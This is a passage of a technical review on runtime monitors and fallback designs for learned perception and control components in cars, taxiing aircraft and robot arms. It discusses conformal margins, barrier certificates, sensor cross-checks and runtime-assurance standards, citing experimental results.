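Here eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the steps. Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Suppose two forecasts in a row are too optimistic and the next one is fine:

| Check | Error exceeds the margin? | Calculation | New level | Share of errors the margin covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) | 0.0955 | 90.45% |
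| 2 | Yes | 0.0955 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) | 0.0910 | 90.90% |
| 3 | No | 0.0910 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 0) | 0.0915 | 90.85% |

A failure lowers the level by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so it takes nine successes to offset one failure. Since the level can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, about one forecast in ten must fail in the long run. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T checks the share of failures differs from δ by at most

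(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With these settings the limit is 181/T, or about two percentage points after 10,000 checks. The proof makes no assumption about the data, but it covers only the long-run average, so it guarantees little for a short drive. The limit can also hold when the alarms are useless. After 23 failures in a row, the level falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite, and the monitor raises an alarm at every step until the level recovers.

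Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices. A fixed margin failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive margin stayed close to its target. Stock prices suit the method because the true value is known the next day. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), which applies the same update to safe control, also relies on seeing the true value after a delay.

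A wide margin makes up for bad forecasts but causes false alarms, so Lin and colleagues also retrain the predictor. The monitor saves the stretches of driving where its forecast was badly wrong and sorts them into clusters. Each new cluster gets its own predictor, and the monitor then uses whichever predictor best fits the car's recent movements. Lin and colleagues keep the old predictors because retraining can make a predictor worse at driving it previously handled well. In one test, a retrained predictor did better at corners but worse on straight sections.

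### Tests with two simulated cars

The first test used a simulated F1Tenth car, a small model racing car, in a square corridor 1.5 metres wide. A policy trained by reinforcement learning steered it using readings from 21 lidar rays. Lin and colleagues created unfamiliar conditions by removing some rays or adding noise. The second test used a race car on a two-lane track. Its policy was trained with one other vehicle and then tested with up to five.

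They compared five versions of the monitor. The first figure in the table is the share of rule violations the monitor missed, and the second is the share of its alarms that were false. All figures are averages over ten trials.

| Monitor | Small car, familiar | Five rays missing | Strongest lidar noise | Race car, up to five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 60% / 7% | 52% / 0% | 21% / 3% | 18% / 29% |
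| Fixed margin | 34% / 32% | 44% / 15% | 10% / 21% | 10% / 33% |
| Zhao and colleagues' margin | 50% / 28% | 55% / 13% | 37% / 13% | 23% / 29% |
| Adaptive margin | 10% / 44% | 44% / 8% | 4% / 39% | 3% / 46% |
| Adaptive margin and retraining | Not applicable | 6% / 24% | 2% / 21% | 2% / 41% |

With the adaptive margin and retraining, the monitor missed very few violations in unfamiliar conditions. Its alarms came on average 4.75 to 4.93 steps before a violation, out of a possible five. The trade-off was many false alarms, two in five for the race car.

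The result for the missing rays depends almost entirely on retraining. Without it, the adaptive margin missed 44 percent of violations, no better than the fixed one. The retrained predictor had already learned from runs with the same fault, and runs that ended in a crash carried 80 percent of the training weight. A miss rate of 44 percent is therefore more realistic for a car that loses five rays for the first time.

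The comparison with Zhao and colleagues reveals little about their method, because something other than their formula must explain the results. The formula can only widen the fixed margin, so on the same calibration data it should miss no more violations than the fixed margin does, but it missed more in every column. On familiar runs of the small car, it covered only 41 percent of the errors, against 92 percent for the fixed margin. Lin and colleagues do show that the method's requirement is hard to meet. They estimated a total variation distance of at least 0.14 even for familiar runs, which is above the highest value the method allows.

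### Monitoring a safety certificate

A forecast of five steps may be too short for a vehicle that needs longer to stop. A *barrier certificate* covers the whole future. It is a function B that gives each state x a number and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every state outside the safe region
- E[B(next state) | current state x] ≤ B(x) for every state inside it

If all three conditions hold, the probability that the system ever leaves the safe region is at most B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. B doesn't rise on average, so it seldom climbs from a low value to 1. If B(x₀) = 0.05, for example, the system leaves the safe region in at most one run in twenty.

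Developers can train a neural network to serve as B, but the third condition is difficult to prove for every state. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) reduce the work by verifying a certificate during operation, and only for the region just ahead of the system. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) describes a monitor that watches for violations of both the rule and the certificate. For some properties, such as eventually settling at a target, a monitor can't observe a violation in a finite run, but it can observe a violation of the certificate's conditions.

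When disturbances are random, a single rise in B proves nothing, since only the average must not rise. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, therefore accumulate evidence with an *e-process*. This is a running quantity M that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops, provided the certificate is valid. It works like the gambler's money in the rain test:

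Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ × (1 + λₜ(B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ)))

M starts at 1, and λₜ is the size of the bet that B will rise. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If the certificate is valid, this happens in at most 5 percent of runs. The guarantee holds without calibration data or an assumption of exchangeability.

The monitor sets each bet from recent changes in B and bets nothing after a net fall. Suppose B falls from 0.4 to 0.02 and then climbs back to 0.4. A monitor that always bets 1/B ends where it began, with M = 1. A monitor that placed the same bets only during the climb would reach M = 20 and raise an alarm. The actual monitor gains somewhat less because it starts betting only after a rise.

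In simulations with a valid certificate, the adaptive monitor raised alarms in at most 0.9 percent of runs from any starting state, well within the 5 percent limit. With each of two invalid certificates, it raised alarms in more than 5 percent of runs from about 80 percent of starting states. The monitor that always bets 1/B did so from 18 and 24 percent of starting states, respectively.

However, an invalid certificate doesn't necessarily mean danger. In one of these systems, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that invalidated the certificate but never pushed the system out of the safe region. With a stricter threshold early in the run, the monitor still raised alarms in 47 percent of a million runs. Lin and colleagues' objection to monitors of unfamiliar inputs applies here too. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a system may also move towards danger without an alarm if its movements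 remain consistent with the certificate.

They also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by π₀.₅, with faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push. The arm had to stay inside a box-shaped workspace. It left in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the monitor, and in 19 when an alarm could stop it. In some of the remaining failures, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. For this test they lowered the threshold early in each run, which raised the permitted false alarm rate from 10 to about 27 percent, but no fault-free run triggered an alarm. Stopping the arm hardly affected the completion rate, which was already below 7 percent because of the faults.

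### Calculating risk from a Markov model

Lin and colleagues' monitor works only if the system's state is known. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for systems whose state can't be observed directly. It uses a *hidden Markov model*, which lists the possible states, the probability of moving from each state to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The monitor uses the readings so far to calculate how likely each state is and how likely the system is to break the rule within a set number of steps.

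Developers have to learn these probabilities from simulated runs, and rare events leave little data. Skurka and colleagues therefore learn an interval for each probability. If the system has left a state N more times, k of them towards a particular next state, each end of the interval becomes

(n × old value + k) / (n + N)

where n measures how much data the old interval represents. Suppose the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and n is 10. After 90 new observations, 27 of which lead to the state in question, it runs from 0.28 to 0.36. If the new data contradict the old interval, the method uses a smaller n so that the interval moves faster.

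The monitor then reports the highest risk that the intervals allow. One of their examples is an aircraft that must abort its landing if a ground vehicle might come too close. Suppose the camera can't show whether a vehicle beside the runway is about to cross. If the learned probability of a crossing is between 0.1 and 0.3, and a crossing would certainly break the rule, the monitor reports a risk of 0.3.

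Skurka and colleagues compared the results with those of an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities. In a task with two robots, a model with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observed sequences, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. But the test systems were themselves Markov models, and the learner usually knew their states and possible transitions. When some state variables were withheld in a snakes-and-ladders game, the interval model also underestimated the risk at times. The method also had trouble with large models. For an airport model with 10,760 states, the estimates were far from the ideal monitor's, and the computation for a model with 21,520 states didn't finish within 12 hours. The intervals also describe only the conditions in the simulated runs. If ground vehicles start to behave differently, the intervals don't widen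 until the developers collect new data.

### When the state estimate is wrong

All of these monitors need someone to define what counts as unsafe. That is easy when the rule is a minimum distance or the edge of a workspace, but much harder for a robot that folds cloth, where a failure may be only a bad crease.

A more serious problem is that Lin and colleagues assume the monitor knows the exact state of the car, the map and all obstacles. In their corridor test, the lidar faults affected only the controller, while the monitor still received the car's true position. A real car with faulty lidar may have no way to get its true position.

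If the emergency brake's estimator is off by 11 metres, about as much as in the heavy rain, it can put an obstacle 4 metres away at 15 metres. The rule requires 2 metres, so the monitor calculates a ρ of 13 when the true value is 2. The adaptive margin won't correct this, because the monitor checks its forecasts against later estimates from the same component. If every estimate is 11 metres too high, the forecasts appear accurate and the margin stays small. The monitor can detect only a change in the error between forecast and check. The guarantee therefore applies to the estimated distance, and the car can hit the obstacle without violating the guarantee.

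Errors about other road users have the same effect. In the Tempe crash, wrong classifications led to wrong forecasts of the woman's path. If a detector misses a pedestrian altogether, the monitor has no obstacle to apply the rule to.

One remedy is to replace the single estimate with a set of states that could have produced it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes such a method for cars that keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. Developers calculate beforehand how far the camera-based estimates may be from the truth, and during driving the system uses a measure of risk to choose which of the possible states the controller should act on. If the estimate is 30 metres but the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 35, the controller might brake as if it were 22. In 45 simulated scenarios where the original system broke the safety rule, the correction kept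 the car safe in 73 percent and lengthened those trips by 2.8 percent on average. It failed in the rest, where errors sometimes fell outside the ranges calculated beforehand.

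## Checking components against each other and switching to a fallback

If the emergency brake also had a radar, it could detect an 11-metre error in the camera's distance estimate almost at once. On this view, a failure goes unnoticed because no other part of the system checks the output, so engineers should change the system's design instead of looking for a better detector for one component. The system needs a second source to compare with the first, and a safe action to take when the two disagree.

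Aircraft engineers have another reason to take this approach. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Developers normally provide it by tracing each piece of code back to a requirement, but nobody can do this for a neural network, as Cofer (2020) points out in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Cofer accepts that the network may behave in unintended ways and designs the rest of the system to stay safe when it does.

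### What a disagreement reveals

Suppose a car has three obstacle detectors, which use a camera, a lidar and a radar, and its software compares every pair of outputs. The results depend on which detectors are wrong:

| Wrong detectors | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
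| Radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera and lidar, with the same error | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| All three, with the same error | Agree | Agree | Agree |

With only a camera and a lidar, a disagreement shows that at least one detector is wrong, but not which. Adding a radar identifies the faulty detector if only one is wrong, because that detector disagrees with both of the others. But if the camera and the lidar miss the same pedestrian, the results are the same as when the radar detects a pedestrian who isn't there, and a majority vote rejects the only correct detector. If all three miss her, they agree, and comparing them reveals no fault.

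These comparisons can detect a fault as long as one detector is right, but they can locate it reliably only if two are right. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) takes the general rule from research on computers with several processors. To locate any t faults, a system needs at least 2t + 1 units, and at least t others must check each unit. A further condition ensures that the checks connect the units well enough. An extra sensor therefore adds little if nothing compares it with the others. In one of the paper's examples, five processors form a ring in which each checks the next. Five units would be enough to locate two faults, but only one other processor checks each, so the ring can locate just one.

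A single sensor can also provide several measurements to compare. A GPS receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position, and if it receives more, it can check whether all the signals fit the same position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts this check to an aircraft that estimates its position from camera images. A network locates several features in the image and estimates the uncertainty σ of each. In the standard version of the check, the monitor finds the position that fits them best and calculates how far each feature lies from where it should then appear, a distance r. It raises an alarm if the sum

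Σ (rᵢ/σᵢ)²

is too large. One misplaced feature increases the sum. If the network shifts every feature in a consistent way, however, they may all fit the same wrong position, and the sum stays small.

### Working back from test results to faults

Real perception software has more parts than three detectors, and its checks are sometimes wrong. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) organise the checks in a *diagnostic graph*. They list the ways each module and each output can fail, such as a missed object or a wrong position. Each test returns pass or fail, and the graph links it to the failures it covers. The graph also contains prior knowledge, for example that a module has failed if its output is wrong. The method doesn't require access to the inside of any module, and a test can be another kind of monitor, such as an alarm for high uncertainty.

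The monitor has to work back from the test results to the faults. One method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains every failed test. If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, a single camera fault explains both disagreements, so the monitor reports a camera fault.

Another method uses probabilities. Let dᵢ be the probability that a test detects fault i when it is present, and aᵢ the probability that the test raises a false alarm about it when it isn't. Then

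P(test passes) = product of (1 − dᵢ) over the faults present × product of (1 − aᵢ) over the faults absent

Suppose a test compares the camera and the radar, with d = 0.9 and a = 0.02 for both. The test passes with a probability of about 0.96 if both detectors are right and about 0.10 if one is wrong. Developers estimate such values from simulated runs with known faults. They also estimate how often each fault occurs, and the monitor uses these estimates to search for the most probable combination of faults. Antonante and colleagues call this model a *factor graph*. Unlike a majority vote, it can show which of two disagreeing sources is more likely to be wrong. If the camera is wrong 5 percent of the time and the radar 1 percent, a disagreement is about five times as likely to come from the camera.

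If both detectors are wrong, this formula gives the test a probability of only 0.01 of passing, because it treats each fault as a separate chance of detection. But two detectors that miss the same pedestrian agree with each other, so the test would almost certainly pass. Antonante and colleagues recognise this problem elsewhere in the paper, and the graph can use other formulas. One of their simpler models lets a test pass when everything it covers has failed.

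The number of faults that the monitor can always locate depends heavily on how reliable the tests are. For the driving software in the researchers' experiments, the number is five if every test works perfectly and three if a test may pass when all the failures it covers are present. It drops to zero if a test may pass whenever any failure is present, and the researchers describe this kind of test as the easiest to implement. A monitor with such tests may still locate many faults, but it isn't guaranteed to.

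### Tests on the Apollo driving software

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately with a camera, a lidar and a radar, then merges the results into a fourth output. The researchers ran three tests on every pair of these four outputs. The first checks whether both outputs contain the same number of obstacles in the area both sensors cover. The second checks whether matching obstacles are within 2.5 metres of each other, and the third checks whether they belong to the same class. The monitor ran all 18 tests every 0.3 seconds.

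The scenarios included an overturned truck, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys on the road, at different times of day and in different weather. The researchers collected 1,650 sets of test results, used 1,320 for training and tested the monitors on 165. They also tried two simple rules. One assumes that when a test fails, every failure it covers is present. The other always assigns the fault to the less reliable source, in a fixed order that puts radar first and camera last.

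| Method | Faults in outputs judged correctly | Faults in modules judged correctly | Correct on whether any output was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 88.5% |
| Smallest set of faults | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Fault in the less reliable source | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Fault in everything the test covers | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

The figures in the first column look better than they are because most outputs were correct. The published percentages imply that the test data contained 146 of 1,980 possible output faults, so a monitor that never reported a fault would score 92.6 percent. The factor graph found 98 of the 146 faults, missing about a third, and reported 17 that weren't there.

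The last column shows that the factor graph is no better at simply detecting that a fault exists. It sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm, while the other methods in the table report a fault whenever a test fails. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple rule is enough for detection. The factor graph is useful when the response depends on where the fault is, for example if the car can keep driving without its camera but not without its lidar.

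Comparing outputs over time also helped. When the researchers combined results from two successive moments and added tests between them, the share of reported output faults that were real rose from around 90 percent to 97 percent for the best method. The factor graph took less than 4 milliseconds in either case, so computing time isn't an obstacle.

In another scenario, which was not used in training, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the factor graph correctly reported a camera fault 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and could brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten runs with different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

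But the alarm stopped for a few metres on the way, because the deer had left the radar's field of view and the camera and lidar both missed it. Both showed a clear road, so the tests passed and the monitor reported no fault. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could take into account that an obstacle which has just left one sensor's view probably still exists. They didn't connect the alarm to the brakes, so the experiment shows that there was time to stop, not that the car would have stopped.

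### Handing over to a simpler controller

An alarm prevents an accident only if the system then responds safely. The classic design for this is the *Simplex architecture*, which Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A switch monitors the system's state and hands control to the simple controller before the system breaks a safety rule, while recovery is still possible.

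For a car whose fallback only brakes, the switch can use a short formula. If v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration, it has to hand over when

distance to the obstacle ≤ v²/(2a) + v × delay + safety margin

At 27 metres per second, with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a margin of 2 metres, the switch takes over at about 65 metres. The learned controller may do anything at 80 metres, even accelerate, as long as the switch acts when the formula requires it. The safety argument therefore depends on the switch and the brakes, not the neural network. It also depends on the distance being correct, so a takeover also needs the cross-checks.

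Engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks themselves. In the best-known example, a human pilot takes the place of the complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a student pilot who fainted in a tight turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, pulled it out of the dive and saved him.

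The success of Auto GCAS shows that a simple automatic system can take over safely in a real emergency. But Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, so its success doesn't show how well a monitor can supervise a neural network. Its task is also unusually clear, because it can calculate from the aircraft's position and a terrain map whether a collision is coming.

### An aircraft that slows down before it stops

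Cofer's design is for an aircraft that taxis on its own. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. The design must keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and avoid unnecessary stops on the runway.

Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. The GPS monitor, which normally has priority, adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. A second monitor looks for the centreline in the image with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and it can correct the GPS position. When both are unavailable, an inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations from the last good position.

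A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then uses the aircraft's current position, and the position where it would come to a stop, to issue one of three commands:

- NORMAL leaves the network in charge.
- SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.
- HALT stops the aircraft.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. It helps the aircraft resume after a stop but doesn't trigger one. Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with a proof that both components meet those specifications.

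The network is still useful even though GPS can also measure the distance from the centreline. The monitor only has to detect when the aircraft is getting close to the edge, so its estimate can be rougher than the network's, and the network can keep steering when GPS drops out. Cofer questions more generally whether engineers can always define monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for a painted line on a runway, but they would probably need another neural network to check whether a camera has missed a pedestrian.

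Cofer tested the design in simulation with a deliberately bad network. In one run, the network had been trained only on morning images, and the aircraft taxied at four in the afternoon. In another, the training images came from the afternoon, and the aircraft taxied at noon. According to Cofer, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The demonstration used Boeing's autonomous taxiing platform, according to Assured Autonomy, the website of the DARPA programme. Neither source gives the number of runs or needless stops. The demonstration shows that the design can keep the aircraft safe when the network has this kind of fault, but not how reliably it does so.

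Collins and Boeing engineers later tested collision avoidance in flight, which is harder because an aircraft in the air can't stop. They presented the results in 2022 as *Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance*. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), other researchers worked with the VISTA F-16, a fighter jet used for flight research. Their guardrails are control barrier functions, which usually change a dangerous command just enough to keep the aircraft within safe limits, instead of switching to another controller.

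### The time budget

A takeover works only if detection, switching and the safe action together take less time than the accident. In the rain experiment on the emergency brake, one of the monitors took 0.93 seconds on average to raise an alarm, or about 19 images. The table converts this delay into distance at 27 metres per second and adds the other steps, using a braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared:

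| Step | Time | Distance at 27 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor collects enough evidence | 0.93 s | 25 m |
| Wait for the switch, if it runs 10 times a second | Up to 0.1 s | Up to 3 m |
| Brakes stop the car | 4.5 s | 61 m |

The total is about 89 metres. If the problem starts when the obstacle is closer than that and the car hasn't begun to slow down, this monitor can't prevent the collision. The car in the rain experiment started about 100 metres from the obstacle, so it had a margin of only 11 metres, or 0.4 seconds.

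Braking takes up most of the distance, but engineers can do little about it except make the car drive more slowly. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, and Cofer's SLOW command uses this effect. The deer scenario looks favourable partly because the car was slow. If its speed was steady, the first alarm came when the deer was about 60 metres away. At 27 metres per second, the car would have needed all of that distance for braking alone.

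The switch can also use up a large share of the budget. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes another taxiing aircraft, whose monitor typically runs once or ten times a second. At once a second, the car could travel up to 27 metres between checks. One rule in the paper raises an alarm when a large heading error has lasted about ten seconds, which filters out brief errors that the controller corrects by itself. A taxiing aircraft may have that much time, but a car on a motorway would travel 270 metres before the alarm.

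### Dangerous stops and needless takeovers

Stopping isn't always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues that no response is safe in every situation. A robot that stops while balancing may fall over, and one that stops while carrying a load may drop it. An aircraft that stops on a runway may block one that is landing. Designers therefore have to find the least dangerous action for each situation, such as putting the load down before stopping. A fallback like this is more complicated than braking, so it's harder to verify.

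Handing control to a person has similar limits. According to the survey, operators can do little if the alarm comes too late or if they lack the information, time or authority to act. They may also be unprepared, like the operator in Tempe, who was watching a television show.

Needless takeovers are dangerous too if the fallback is a sudden stop in traffic. They also make the system less useful, and people may switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting. In the Apollo tests, when an output fault was absent, the factor graph still reported it about 0.9 percent of the time. It checks for twelve such faults every 0.3 seconds, so the same rate in ordinary driving would produce more than a thousand false reports an hour, though many would come in a row from the same cause. The real number should be lower because the test scenarios were deliberately difficult, but a car still couldn't make an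 emergency stop at every report.

The threshold matters just as much when the monitor measures the system's state perfectly. In simulations, He and colleagues taxied an aircraft from many starting positions and headings, and counted a run as a failure if the aircraft ever strayed further from the centreline than a set limit. Almost every run failed with a limit of 30 feet, about half succeeded with 40 feet, and all succeeded with a very large limit. A monitor that stopped the aircraft at 30 feet would therefore make it almost useless, while one with a very large limit could let it leave the runway. Runs that started left of the centreline succeeded more often, which may point to a weakness in the training images, the camera position or the controller. Fixing such a weakness would do more good than adjusting the threshold.

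A monitor can limit needless takeovers by waiting as long as possible. Auto GCAS manoeuvres only after a human pilot would have done so, to avoid disturbing the mission. It can wait because it can calculate how much time is left. A monitor that only detects that an image is unfamiliar can't make that calculation, so a mild first response like Cofer's SLOW command is more suitable. A false alarm then causes a short delay instead of a full stop.

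### A running estimate of risk

The right response to an alarm also depends on how much the detected problem raises the risk. Blurred camera images matter less on an empty runway than beside a parked aircraft. Engineers normally deal with such questions before operation, in the safety case. They might argue that an aircraft stays near the centreline, citing tests as evidence and assuming that the camera images in operation resemble those in the tests. An alarm about an unfamiliar image shows that this assumption may no longer hold, which leaves part of the argument without support while the aircraft is still moving.

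Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, turn one such claim into a number that a computer can update. For a taxiing aircraft, they calculate

P(distance from the centreline < 2 metres)

The method divides the width of the runway into nine strips, seven of which lie within 2 metres of the centreline. At each moment, a statistical model estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each strip, using the camera image, the previous position, and the network's previous estimates, which determined how the aircraft steered. The model also includes an alarm for unfamiliar images, and if it goes off, the model gives the current image less weight as evidence of the aircraft's position. Adding up the probabilities of the seven central strips gives the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. Running the model forward without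 new images gives a forecast.

Asaadi and colleagues designed the model to give all nine strips the same probability when the data are unlike those used to build it. This is a sensible way to represent ignorance, but the probabilities of the seven central strips then add up to 7/9, or 78 percent. A system that slowed down only when this total fell below 70 percent would carry on even though the model had no information about the aircraft's position.

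They also suggest using the number for decisions during a mission and revising the written argument between missions, since the argument exists mainly to convince people.

ReSonAte, a framework that the Vanderbilt group published in 2021, estimates the risk of an accident more directly. It uses *bow-tie diagrams*, in which threats on the left lead to a dangerous event in the middle and then to possible accidents on the right. Barriers between these stages, such as emergency braking, may stop the sequence. The probability that a barrier works depends on the current conditions, including the state of the monitors. Suppose a car meets a sudden obstacle twice an hour, and its braking fails once in 1,000 cases when the monitor raises no alarm but once in 20 when it does. The estimated risk then rises from 0.002 to 0.1 collisions an hour when the monitor raises an alarm, and the system can slow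 down until the risk is acceptable again. Developers have to obtain the two failure rates from simulations or past operation, and errors in those rates make the estimate less accurate.

NASA has taken a similar approach with small drones. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) presents an onboard system that follows the principles of runtime assurance. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests in which the system assessed risks to the drone, such as loss of control. In a second series of tests, the system also selected a response and sent the commands to the aircraft, which showed that every step from assessing a risk to responding can run on board.

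### What aviation standards ask of a monitor

The main standard for this design is ASTM International's F3269. The 2017 version describes how to keep an unmanned aircraft within safe limits when it contains a "complex function", a term that Cofer applies to learned components. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes the 2017 and 2021 versions as the first recommendations for certifying runtime assurance.

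He and colleagues modelled their taxiing system on the 2021 version. The complex function sends its output through a switch. The monitor reads this output and other aircraft data, and can also use especially reliable external data, such as a pilot's input or a redundant sensor. If the monitor detects a violation of an important property, the switch selects a fallback, which may be a simple navigation method based on speed and heading, or a full stop and a call to a remote operator.

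The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied automatic landing as a test case for machine learning. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone cite its report as an acknowledgement that there were still no standard methods for showing such systems to be trustworthy. In its later concept paper on machine learning, which reached its second issue in 2024, the agency asks developers for a way to monitor whether a component's inputs stay within the conditions for which they have established its performance. F3269 emphasises keeping the aircraft's behaviour safe, so the two documents call for different monitors, and an aircraft may need both.

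According to Cofer, manufacturers hope F3269 will let developers keep improving the learned component without recertifying the aircraft each time, provided the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts the monitors and the fallback as sufficient. Avoiding recertification would remove a major obstacle to using neural networks in aircraft. But a new version of the network may fail in ways that the old one didn't, and the monitors would have to catch failures that their developers had never seen.

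## Whether an unfamiliar input means a wrong output

In Cofer's taxiing aircraft, the monitor that looks for unfamiliar images can't stop the aircraft by itself, but in Cai and Koutsoukos's emergency brake, the same kind of monitor provides the only warning. The choice between these designs depends on how often an unfamiliar input leads to a wrong output, and researchers disagree about that.

### Four cases

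Hodge and colleagues draw the situations that a system can meet as a map of nested regions. The operational design domain lies inside the real world, and the part that the trained model covers lies inside the domain. Within that part there are gaps, where the model failed to learn something despite having the data. The table places their three traffic sign examples on this map and adds an ordinary sign:

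| Region | Example | Familiar? | Likely output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | Chinese sign | No | Wrong |
| Inside the domain, poorly covered by the data | Rare European sign | No | Wrong |
| Gap in what the model learned | Sign sacrificed for a better overall score | Yes | Wrong |
| Rest of the model's coverage | Common European sign | Yes | Right |

The fourth combination, an unfamiliar input with a correct output, is also possible. A Chinese speed limit sign shows a number in a red circle, much like a European one, so the detector might well read it correctly.

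Hodge and colleagues count the gaps as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. Under that definition, almost every error is an out-of-distribution error, which seems to remove the disagreement. But a monitor that compares images with the training data still won't find the gaps, because the training data contain many similar images.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a component receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It is wrong on 5 percent of the familiar inputs and 30 percent of the unfamiliar ones:

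| | Right output | Wrong output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unfamiliar | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

In this example, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs raises 100 alarms, one for each unfamiliar input and none for familiar ones. When it is used to detect errors, 70 of those alarms are false, and it catches only 30 of the 75 errors, or 40 percent. It misses most errors even though unfamiliar inputs are six times as likely as familiar ones to produce an error.

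The share of errors the detector catches depends heavily on how often the component is wrong on familiar inputs. If it made 9 errors on those inputs instead of 45, the same detector would catch 30 of 39 errors, or 77 percent.

### A perfect novelty detector that misses errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real task is to reject wrong outputs and that novelty is only a stand-in for them. They define a component's *scope* as the set of inputs on which it is right:

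D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the component's output and Ω(x) is the correct answer. An input outside this set is called "out-of-model-scope". The scope is specific to one network, so retraining the network changes it, even if the training data stay the same.

They also object that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. One of their networks classified 93.7 percent of ordinary test images correctly. As they made the images brighter in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent. The images had clearly changed after the first step, but a monitor that rejected them all would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one.

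To test how well novelty indicates error, the researchers took three sets of familiar images and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three contained deliberate attacks. With two networks, this gave 54 combinations. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector. Even with new classes, where every output for an unfamiliar image has to be wrong, this detector typically missed more than 7 percent of the errors. It did worse with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many right answers.

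The figure of 7 percent depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network with 93.7 percent accuracy receives 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images of new classes. It makes 630 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, and the perfect detector catches 94 percent of all the errors. If only 100 images show new classes, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14 percent. Most vehicles probably rarely encounter new kinds of object, so for a component with this error rate, the experiment makes novelty detection look better than it would be in operation.

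Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed with the goal. The activation boxes of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by how well it detects novelty could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites three further studies in which methods optimised for detecting novelty generally did less well at detecting failures.

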